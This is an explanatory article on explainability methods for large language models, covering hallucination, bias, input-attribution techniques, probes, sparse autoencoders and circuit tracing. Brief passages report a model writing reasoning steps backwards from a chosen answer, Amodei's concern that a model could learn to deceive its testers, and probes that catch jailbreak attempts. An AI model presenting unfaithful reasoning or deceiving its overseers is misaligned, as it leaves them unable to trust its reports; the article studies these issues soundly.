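# Explainable AI and source citation as partial answers to the black-box problem in large language models

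## The black-box problem and the questions an explanation can answer

A large language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that writes text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but neither their users nor the companies that make them can fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. Researchers call such a system a black box because people can see what goes in and what comes out but do not understand what happens in between. Explainable AI is the field that tries to give people the reasons behind an AI system's outputs. Source citation, in which a chatbot attaches documents to its statements, lets a reader check a claim but does not explain the model.

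### How a prompt becomes an answer

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state for "bank" depends on whether "river" or "loan" appeared nearby.

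The operation that lets one token affect another is self-attention. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give its formula:

Z = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are tables with one row per token. The model computes them by multiplying each token's current list of numbers by weights it learned in training. Multiplying Q by K gives each pair of tokens a score for how much one should draw on the other. The model divides these scores by √d, where d is the length of a query row, to keep them in a workable range. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The model uses these shares to combine the rows of V into Z, which holds a new list for each token, drawn mostly from the tokens that scored high.

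After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the whole procedure, so a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds.

The model's behavior depends on its weights, the learned numbers inside the function. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model predicts text well, and no programmer chooses them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that such systems "are grown more than they are built".

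A large language model's weights file contains billions of unlabelled numbers. None is marked "France" or "birthday", and each contributes to many unrelated answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that a model performs billions of computations for every word, and describes them as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". With enough time, a person could do all the multiplications by hand and get the same next token as the model, but still be unable to explain the result in a way that would mean anything to another person.

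### Secrecy and complexity

A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for any human to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. People often confuse these two causes, which Cynthia Rudin (2018) distinguishes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The company does not disclose the formula, but judging by the documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company did. A language model with published weights is the opposite case, since nobody can understand the weights even though they are public.

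The best-known chatbots are opaque in both ways. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) point out that these models run on company servers, where outsiders cannot inspect the weights, and that the raw values would be meaningless to most people anyway. They ask how knowing what makes neuron #2142 activate would help a student with his homework.

Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A law could end secrecy by requiring disclosure, but it would not make the models less complex. Disclosure would still be useful, because outside researchers can study a model's internals only if they have access to them.

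### Hallucination and bias

Opacity would matter less if the answers were always sound. Two faults in particular make people want an explanation.

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Even a correct guess would have been unsupported, because the model had no basis for it. The researchers trace this habit to training and tests that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Tone is also part of the problem. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe hallucinating models as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence.

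DeepSeek-V3 is open source, so secrecy is not what makes it a black box. Anyone can inspect its roughly 600 billion weights, but nobody could find where 15 June came from just by reading them.

Some hallucinations contradict the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Anyone can catch that error by looking at the question. The invented birthday is harder to catch because that takes knowledge from outside the conversation.

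Bias is systematically different treatment of people or groups on grounds that should not matter. Suppose an employer has a model score job applications, and two of them are identical except that one carries a man's name and the other a woman's. If the woman's version scores lower, that single result shows little because chance affects every answer. If women's versions score lower across several hundred such pairs, the model is biased. Different treatment is not bias when the grounds are relevant, as when a model sends people in Leeds and people in Lyon to different clinics because of where they live.

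### Four questions inside "why"

A person who asks why DeepSeek-V3 answered "15 June" could be asking any of four things.

- **What in the prompt mattered?** Perhaps the surname moved the answer, or perhaps only the request for a date did. Changing parts of the prompt and watching the output can help to settle this.
- **What did the model compute?** This concerns the hidden states: whether anything in them stood for a known date, or for the fact that the name was unfamiliar.
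- **What does the model write when someone asks it to explain?** It might reply that it remembered the date from a biography. That reply is more generated text, produced in the same way as the date.
- **What evidence supports the claim?** A birth certificate would do, or a reliable page about the man.

The list stays close to a grouping by Singh and colleagues that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe. It covers scores for parts of the input, explanations in ordinary language, step-by-step reasoning, the model's internals, and "data grounding", which means fetching documents for the model to answer from. Data grounding is an explanation only in a loose sense. Kalai's birth certificate could show that the answer "15 June" is wrong without revealing how the model produced it, and a complete account of the computation could still leave a reader not knowing when Kalai was born. Whether a cited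 document helped to produce the answer is a separate question.

### Explanations that convince and are wrong

The first three questions are about the model, so their answers can be true or false of it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives two standard terms for judging explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can persuade people even when it is unfaithful or the model's answer is wrong.

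Rudin gives an example from criminal justice in which a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record and does not use race. In the data she has worked with, age and record are correlated with race. An analyst who builds a second, simpler model to imitate the first could therefore conclude that the first model predicts re-arrest because a person is black. That explanation might match the predictions quite well, and many people would find it convincing, given the history. But it is a false account of the calculation, because race is not an input.

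Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Since COMPAS is secret, she can only argue that it may not depend on race beyond the link with age and criminal record. But a formula that ignores race can still give black defendants higher scores on average, so the gap in scores can be real even if the explanation is unfaithful to the formula.

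*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a maths example in which Claude settled on the final number first and then worked out steps to reach it. Anyone reading those steps would naturally assume that they had produced the answer.

A plausible but unfaithful explanation is arguably worse than none, since it ends an inquiry that should continue. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* calls this a possible "worst-case scenario" where an explanation carries legal consequences. The paper describes how easily this can happen when developers train a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce explanations that sound human, with no guarantee that they reflect how the model works.

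Rudin goes further and argues that any separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the original everywhere, it would be the original, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads users in the other 10% of cases, and they cannot tell which cases those are. This argument is strong against stand-in models but weaker against explanations that merely leave things out, because a summary of a contract can be accurate in all it includes.

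But an explanation can leave out too much. Rudin prints two almost identical maps of the image areas that a network relied on for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture mattered, but not how the network used it.

### The argument from opacity

Much of the worry about black boxes rests on an argument that people seldom write out:

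1. Nobody can say why a language model answers as it does.
2. A person can catch a fault in an answer only by knowing why the model gave it.
3. So nobody can catch a language model's faults.

If the first two lines are true, the third follows. Hardly anyone would defend the argument this bluntly, but *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a post on the OECD's AI site, comes close. It warns that without explainability it is difficult to determine whether a model's text is discriminatory or incorrect.

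The first premise is mostly true, though "nobody can fully say why" would be more accurate. Amodei, who heads a company that makes these models, concedes that when one of them summarises a document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it produced those words. He also reports that researchers can now trace a small number of the model's computational pathways, out of the millions he expects to exist.

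The second premise is false, as everyday cases show. Ehsan and Riedl asked ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written, and it returned invented author names and an invented place of publication. They spotted the false names at once because they knew who had written the paper. They didn't need access to the model's internals or a theory of what had gone wrong. Someone else could have found the error by checking the paper's first page.

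Detecting bias requires examining more than one output, but it does not require an explanation. In the job-application test above, the employer needs only the scores. Real systems can also be measured from outside. Rudin compares COMPAS's rates of correct and mistaken predictions with those of another model on records from Broward County, Florida, even though the COMPAS formula is secret. In some ways, measuring from outside is better, because an explanation of a single score cannot reveal a pattern that exists only across hundreds of people.

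Amodei, who is concerned about deception, makes the best case for keeping part of the second premise. If a model had learned to mislead people, its visible behaviour would be the least reliable evidence about it. He compares testing for deceit by talking to the model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. Rudin gives a more mundane example, a network that read chest x-rays and had picked up on the word "portable" printed in the image. The word identifies the type of machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Such a network can score well where it was developed and fail at a hospital with different equipment. A test at the second hospital would expose the problem, if someone thought to run one.

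Only some faults stay hidden unless somebody knows why the model answers as it does. These are faults that the model's answers don't reveal, or that appear only in conditions no tester has tried. Testers can find an invented birthday, or a gap in results between two sets of otherwise identical applications, without knowing why the model produced it.

Explanations can still help against hallucination and bias. Checking a model's output is laborious, and errors are easy to miss. ChatGPT's summary also claimed that Ehsan and Riedl's framework had three dimensions, social, technical and cultural, when it has two, and the paper's first author nearly missed the extra one. A warning sign inside the model could show readers where to look. Explanations can also help with repair. A tally of errors can show that a face-recognition system misclassifies women of colour more often than other people, but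 fixing the system requires knowing the cause. In the case that Ehsan and Riedl mention, the cause was who appeared in the training data, which reading the weights would not have shown directly.

### Readable models or tested ones

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin wants designers to avoid the black-box problem by building models that people can read, rather than trying to explain models they can't. She argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, contrary to widespread belief, at least when the data has meaningful columns such as age or number of arrests. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the competing methods differed in performance by at most 1%, and she and her colleagues gained far more by reading their models to find errors in the data and then correcting them.

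Her evidence against COMPAS is a list of three rules that a program called CORELS found in the Broward County records. The list predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. The list is as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. Having that many inputs also makes errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error.

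Rudin has a technical reason to expect similar results elsewhere. A finite set of data usually permits many different models that predict about equally well, a collection she calls the Rashomon set. She suspects that the larger and more varied this set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple model, though she doesn't present this as a theorem. Even where a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally very hard.

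Most of the reply to her argument lies in the conditions she attaches to it. Her case for simple models assumes data with meaningful columns, and a prompt has none. Sparse rules don't suit images either, but there she can point to networks that classify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with stored examples, and these are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. She has no comparable example for a system that writes free text. One policy she suggests would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. This would not affect most uses of chatbots, but it would apply to anyone who uses one for a task that three rules could handle, such as scoring defendants or borrowers from a form.

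The philosopher Alex John London draws on medicine to reach nearly the opposite view. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) summarises his argument before responding to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. London argues that patients have more reason to care whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain how. If an opaque system diagnoses more accurately than an interpretable one, he argues, choosing the interpretable one puts patients at risk. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that risk.

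Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician interprets it, gives it the right amount of trust and acts on it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, which is more common when the algorithm seems opaque to its users. A somewhat less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. This is plausible, but they cite no trial in which it happened. They note that the other side lacked evidence too, since even very accurate medical systems had not yet been shown to benefit patients. Only trials that measure patient outcomes could settle the question.

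London's argument applies only partly to language models. A drug trial tests one substance for one condition, whereas people ask a chatbot about anything, so an error rate from one set of questions may not hold for the next. Even if a model is right 95 times in 100, the reader does not know whether a particular answer is one of the five wrong ones. A doctor who prescribes lithium can at least watch how the patient does, but a reader who is given a false birthday cannot tell that it is wrong without looking it up.

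## Input attribution: which parts of the prompt moved the output

Input attribution gives each part of a prompt, usually a word or a sentence, a score for how much it affected the output. Software often displays the scores as a heatmap, with the most influential words in the darkest colour. Several methods can compute these scores, and their results can differ for the same prompt because they rest on different assumptions about what counts as influence.

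An invented example will help to compare them. An employer asks a model whether to invite an applicant to interview. The application consists of a degree, work experience and a name. The employer runs the model on every combination of these parts and records the probability of the answer "invite to interview".

| Other parts in the prompt | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
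| Degree | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Experience | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Degree and experience | 0.80 | 0.70 |

### Deletion tests and LIME

The simplest method is to delete one part of the prompt and run the model again. The model gives the full application 0.70. Removing the degree lowers the figure to 0.45, and removing the experience lowers it to 0.35. Removing the name raises it to 0.80, so in this test including the name lowers the applicant's figure by 0.10.

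A deletion test measures the effect of each part of the prompt separately. If a prompt states the same fact twice, deleting either copy may change nothing, so both copies score near zero even if the fact decided the answer.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead deletes many random combinations of words. It then fits a simple model to the results, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*. This model is usually a weighted sum with one coefficient per word, which is that word's score. Altered prompts that stay close to the original normally count for more in the fit.

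LIME assumes that effects roughly add up near the original prompt. In the interview example, the degree alone adds 0.20 and the experience alone adds 0.30, but together they add 0.60 rather than 0.50. The result also depends on how much weight each combination gets. If all eight count equally, LIME's score for the name is −0.05. If combinations close to the full application count for much more, the score moves towards the deletion test's −0.10.

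LIME's scores don't necessarily add up to the model's output either. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among LIME's weaknesses and presents Shapley values as the remedy.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the parts of the prompt and the payoff is the model's output. The score for part i is:

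φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of parts that does not include i, |S| is the number of parts in S, n is the number of parts in the whole prompt, and v(S) is the output for S. The second bracket is the change in output when part i is added to S, and the formula adds up these changes over every possible S. The first bracket weights each change so that the total equals the average change over all possible orders for adding the parts one by one.

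With three parts, the weights are 1/3 for joining an empty prompt, 1/6 for joining each single part and 1/3 for joining the other two together. The name changes the output by 0, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.10 in those four cases, so its score is:

(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × −0.05) + (1/6 × −0.05) + (1/3 × −0.10) = −0.05

The same calculation gives 0.225 for the degree and 0.325 for the experience. The three scores add up to 0.50, the difference between the outputs for the empty prompt (0.20) and the full one (0.70).

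Mathematicians like Shapley values because they are the only scores that satisfy all four rules listed in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026). The scores must add up to the total change in the output. Parts that always contribute equally must get equal scores, and a part that never changes the output must get zero. If the output is the sum of two functions, each part's score must be the sum of its scores for those functions.

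The exact calculation needs one model run for every subset of the parts, so n parts need 2ⁿ runs. Three parts need 8 runs, and 30 need more than a billion. KernelSHAP, a common shortcut, runs the model on a sample of subsets and estimates the scores by regression. It favours very small and very large subsets, where the effect of a single part is easiest to see.

Chatbots add another difficulty because random sampling can produce different answers from the same subset. *llmSHAP* (2025) handles this by storing and reusing the output for each subset, so the rules hold, but the scores describe only those stored answers. A sliding-window version in the same paper needs less computation but breaks two of the rules. Its scores need not add up to the total, and equal contributors can get unequal scores.

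None of the rules defines what counts as a "missing" part. The employer in the example deleted the name, but an application without a name is odd, and the model may be reacting to that. Suppose the employer puts in a neutral name instead, and the model gives the figures in the table's right-hand column. Swapping the applicant's name for the neutral one changes nothing, so the name's score becomes 0, while the degree gets 0.20 and the experience 0.30. The earlier −0.05 measured the effect of having any name at all. Both scores are correct, but only the score of 0 compares this applicant with an applicant who has a different name. With other invented numbers, the neutral name could have made the penalty look larger.

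### Gradients

Gradient methods need far fewer runs. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Words can't change by tiny amounts, so these methods compute the gradient for the list of numbers that represents each token. One forward run through the model and one backward calculation give a score for every token. These methods require access to the model's weights.

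The method assumes that the effect of a tiny change predicts the effect of a big one. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* why it may not. A function can be flat at one point and steep elsewhere. If a model is almost certain of its answer, a slight change to any token may have hardly any effect, so a word can score near zero even though deleting it would reverse the answer.

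Integrated Gradients tries to fix this by starting from a neutral input, the baseline, and collecting gradients all the way to the real one. For input j the score is:

(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here x is the real input, b is the baseline, f is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Like Shapley values, the scores add up to the total change in output. They also depend on the baseline, which is often a row of zeros, so how to represent a missing name is still a problem.

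### The dispute over attention

Attention weights, the proportions in which self-attention combines tokens, need no extra computation because the model already calculates them. A heatmap of them shows how the model combined tokens, but not necessarily which tokens it relied on for its output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words moved the output. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient. Average agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. When they shuffled the attention weights among the words, many predictions hardly changed.

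Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. In one hostile film review, the trained network's attention was focused on the word "waste". When they altered the weights to focus on "was", the network still gave the review the same negative score. They conclude that highlighting "waste" as the reason would be misleading.

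Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the finding about rankings but not the argument from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text after training, so they had not shown that any trained network would behave that way. Some of the datasets were also poor tests, because attention can't explain much in a task that hardly needs it. On one set of news articles, a network that had to attend to every word equally scored 0.960 on a standard measure of accuracy, against 0.964 for normal attention.

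In one experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter used a simpler network that looked at each word on its own. It scored 0.905 on film reviews when given the LSTM's attention weights, and 0.863 when all words were weighted equally. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network they had trained to attend differently from the LSTM while making similar predictions. The LSTM's attention was therefore not arbitrary. They argue that attention can provide an explanation without being the only one.

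The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention picks out words that are useful for the task. But attention is faithful only if it picks out the words that moved this network's prediction, and a useful word may not have done so. Jain and Wallace's doubts about faithfulness therefore still stand. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) favours methods that trace the output back to the input. It notes that even in translation, where researchers first displayed attention as an explanation, these methods match words between languages better than attention does.

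Both experiments used small classifiers, so their results may not hold for a chatbot, but one likely cause of them is also present in large language models. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention misleads because the network applies it to hidden states that already mix information from the whole text. A large language model repeats this mixing at every layer, so heavy attention to the position of "waste" may reflect information that came from another word.

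### A theorem about nearby changes

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have a stronger mathematical basis than attention, but in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a limit on what these methods can reveal. The limit applies to any method with two properties. First, the method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

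"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" examines whether scores from methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can show what a model would do if one input changed a little. For example, a user might want to know whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan, or whether the watermark on an x-ray affects the diagnosis. The paper proves that, for a sufficiently flexible class of models, nobody can guarantee a better answer from these scores than from random guessing. If a test based on the scores is guaranteed to catch 80% of the cases in which an input matters, it cannot also guarantee a false-alarm rate below 80%.

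The reason is easiest to see with a single input, where the score must equal the model's output at the real value minus its average output at the baseline. Two models could give the same score even if, at the real value, one model's output rises as the input increases and the other's falls. The applicant should then get opposite advice for the two models, despite the identical scores.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on real models, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on neural networks trained on five tables of data and three sets of images. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because those networks were simple, but no method did well on the images.

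They did not test language models, and their proof assumes inputs that can take many values, whereas each part of the interview example is either present or absent. The lesson still applies, because a Shapley value of 0.225 for the degree compares having the degree with not having it and does not show whether a better degree would help the applicant. The employer could find out by entering the better degree and running the model again.

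Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach and calculate how many runs it can take. They need roughly 20,000 runs to detect over 90% of models that are sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark with no false alarms, even assuming a limit on how sharply the output can change.

### When the output is a long text

The interview example had one probability to explain, but a chatbot's answer may be 300 tokens long, so the analyst has to decide what counts as the output.

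One option is to explain a single token of the answer. The answer's earlier tokens then count as input, and they may matter more than the prompt. For example, a model may write "York" largely because it has just written "New". Explaining all of a 300-token answer this way would take 300 heatmaps, one for each token.

HETA, the method of Pramanik and colleagues, explains one output token at a time. It multiplies a measure of how attention carries information to that token by a combination of the output's curvature, which can be large where the gradient is zero, and how much masking a word changes the prediction. To test it, they built 2,000 passages that each joined part of a story to a science text containing the answer to a question, and checked whether the scores fell on the science text. HETA came first among ten methods on all four models, but the size of its lead is hard to interpret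 because its reported results run from 4.25 to 5.10, while the paper's definition allows a maximum of 1. Two other language models had also chosen the "correct" words, so the test measured agreement with those models' choices about what should matter.

Another option is to explain the whole answer at once. Software appends the original answer to each altered prompt and adds up the log-probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. This takes only one run per altered prompt, but it counts a good paraphrase as a different answer.

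Shilpika and colleagues take this approach. Their score for a prompt token is:

A = log [ P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The paper's method replaces the unknown token with every token in the model's vocabulary, rather than deleting it or choosing a neutral one, and weights each replacement by the probability the model gives it in that position. This is a principled way to handle the missing name, but it takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a prompt of 20 tokens would need two million substitutions. The paper suggests trying only the most likely tokens in future work.

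On four tests of faithfulness, their method usually beat or came close to five others, including LIME and deletion. The evidence is thin because it comes from seven prompts and six models with fewer than two billion parameters each.

The remaining option is to let the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how far the answer's meaning has moved. This works on chatbots that don't reveal probabilities. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) does this with a method related to LIME, tested on older versions of GPT, LLaMA and Claude. With 60 altered prompts, one explanation took between two and just over six minutes.

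Dehghani's heatmaps agreed well with labels set by hand, ranking a word labelled important above an unimportant one 84% to 88% of the time. This agreement is evidence of plausibility, since the labels record what a person expected to matter. The other results are weaker. Adding three asterisks to the end of a prompt should not change the explanation, but the overlap between the scores before and after, where 1 is perfect, was only 0.62 for GPT and about 0.45 for the other two. When Dehghani fitted the simple model to 256 altered versions of "What is the meaning of life?", it accounted for 24% to 43% of the variation in the answers. It had accounted for around 70% with 32 versions, which suggests that the small sample made the fit look better than it was.

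### Problems with the faithfulness tests

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing the words with the highest scores, which should change the output a lot, and by keeping only those words, which should change it very little. Removing words outright can make a prompt so strange that the resulting output means little, so a newer version of the test blanks out words at random, using each word's score as its probability of being kept.

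Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method may look more faithful in this version simply because its scores keep more of the prompt. A method that gives every word a score of 0.8 keeps 80% of the prompt, while one that gives 0.9 to one word in ten and 0.1 to the rest keeps 18%. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same share of words. On the corrected test of keeping the important words, no method was consistently best. Pramanik and colleagues used the uncorrected tests, so part of HETA's reported advantage in faithfulness could come from this flaw.

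Another difficulty is that removing a sentence from the prompt may change nothing if the model learned the same information in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing sentences from prompts for short biographies had a limited effect with every method, because a model can write plausible text without them.

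### What a score shows about a false or biased answer

Shilpika and colleagues asked their models, "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?" Of the five whose results they plot, only Llama avoided an incorrect response. If a model replies with a year, a high score for the word "year" would help explain why, but it would not show that the trip never happened. Someone who asked when Einstein visited Japan, which he did, might get an almost identical heatmap, because the scores measure the influence of the question's words, and true and false answers both depend on those words.

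Attribution can still help repair a bad answer. Llama gave a muddled reply to a question about a short text labelled "Passage". Part of that label had a negative score, meaning that replacing it with other tokens made the model more likely to give the same reply. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", Llama answered clearly and correctly. However, they already knew that the first reply was poor.

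An attribution score is at most a reason to investigate further for bias. Dehghani compared prompts that asked for the meaning of life from men's and women's perspectives and found that GPT-3.5 gave more weight to "women" than to "men", which Dehghani treats as a possible sign of bias. But the unequal weights do not show that either group got a worse answer, and anyone who asks for women's perspective wants that word to affect the answer.

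In the interview example, the name's score was −0.05 or 0 depending on what replaced it, and you can't tell from either score whether the model is fair. The −0.05 might apply equally to every name. The model could also be unfair even if the name's score is 0, because the degree might come from a women's college and the model might mark it down for that. The penalty would then be part of the degree's score, which could still be positive. Finding it would require comparing groups of applicants.

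## Reading the model's internal computation

Input attribution can show that a word affected the answer, but not what the model computed from it. To study that computation, researchers with access to the weights can record the hidden state of every token at every layer, which shows what information the states contain. They can also change some of the numbers in those states partway through a run and see how the output differs, which tests whether the model uses that information.

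The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" can illustrate all the main tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, correctly completes it with "Austin". A person would probably first identify the state as Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, and then recall its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

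### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a hidden state. To build one for Texas, a researcher would collect prompts that imply Texas without naming it, add prompts about other states, and record a hidden state from each. Training then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe's output is:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is one more learned number. The dot product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function turns the total into a probability.

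Suppose h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and training produced the weights (1.2, 0.4, −0.8) and b = −0.5. The total would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1. The sigmoid of 1.1 is about 0.75, so the probe would give about a 75% chance that the prompt concerns Texas. Real hidden states are much longer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each has 2,304 numbers.

Probes take little compute and can work very well. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The probes detected it almost perfectly, even in prompts from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's safety training).

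But a probe finds only the property that someone trained it to find, and its success doesn't mean that the model uses the information. The Texas probe might work because the hidden state still carries the word "Dallas" and the probe learned to group Dallas with Houston and San Antonio. In that case the probe would supply the link between Dallas and Texas, and the model might not compute it.

### Sparse autoencoders

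A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no list of properties in advance. It rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers in a hidden state by giving each concept its own direction. Since only a few concepts are active at once, they can share the same numbers without much interference. An SAE tries to recover the directions by rewriting each hidden state as a sum:

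h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Each d is a direction the SAE has learned, each z is the strength of that direction in this hidden state, and b is a constant list of numbers. Almost all the z values are zero. For the Dallas prompt, the sum might be 3.1 × "Texas" plus 1.4 × "capital city" plus smaller terms.

The SAE calculates the z values from h with another set of learned weights. In the standard version, training minimises:

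‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt hidden state. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h, the second penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 directions, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

The directions come without names, so a person or another language model reads the texts in which a direction is most active and writes a label, such as "Texas". A direction counts as a feature only if it corresponds to a recognisable concept. Labels can be too broad, as with one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is labelled "Texas" but responds to text about law and government in Texas.

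Like a probe, an SAE only describes what a hidden state contains. Neither tool shows that "Texas" had any effect on "Austin".

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests for an effect by combining two runs. Suppose the clean prompt is the one about Dallas, and the corrupted prompt is the same except that it names Oakland. The researcher runs the model on the Oakland prompt but, at one layer, replaces the last token's hidden state with the one recorded in the Dallas run. If that hidden state carries what the model needs for "Austin", the output should move towards "Austin". The score is:

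(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the probability of "Austin" in that run. With invented figures of 0.80 for the clean run, 0.05 for the corrupted run and 0.50 for the patched run, the score is 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60, meaning the patch restored 60% of the difference in probability between the clean and corrupted runs. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The researcher can repeat the test at different layers and tokens to find where the information matters.

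The 0.60 does not mean that this hidden state accounts for 60% of the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny system in which two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output switches on if either part is on. Patching either part alone into a corrupted run gives a score of 1. But switching off only one of them in a clean run changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output on. A researcher who ran only the second test could conclude that neither part matters. Large networks often have redundant parts like these.

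### Tracing Dallas to Austin

Patching requires some idea of where to look, which an attribution graph can supply by linking features into a chain from the prompt to the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method starts by replacing part of the model with a substitute introduced in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Besides self-attention, each layer contains a block of artificial neurons that processes each token's hidden state separately. Single neurons are hard to label because they respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for these blocks made of 30 million features. It gives roughly the same results with only a few features active at a time.

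On any prompt, the replacement model's values differ somewhat from the original's, so the researchers add "error nodes" that make up the difference but have no interpretation. They also copy the attention weights from the original model and hold them fixed. Software can then calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers each later feature and the output token. The software then removes the weak links, and a person groups features with similar meanings.

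In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital. The "Texas" features and this group together activate features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which looks like the memorised shortcut.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" group, "Texas" weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, it gave completions that were not capitals.

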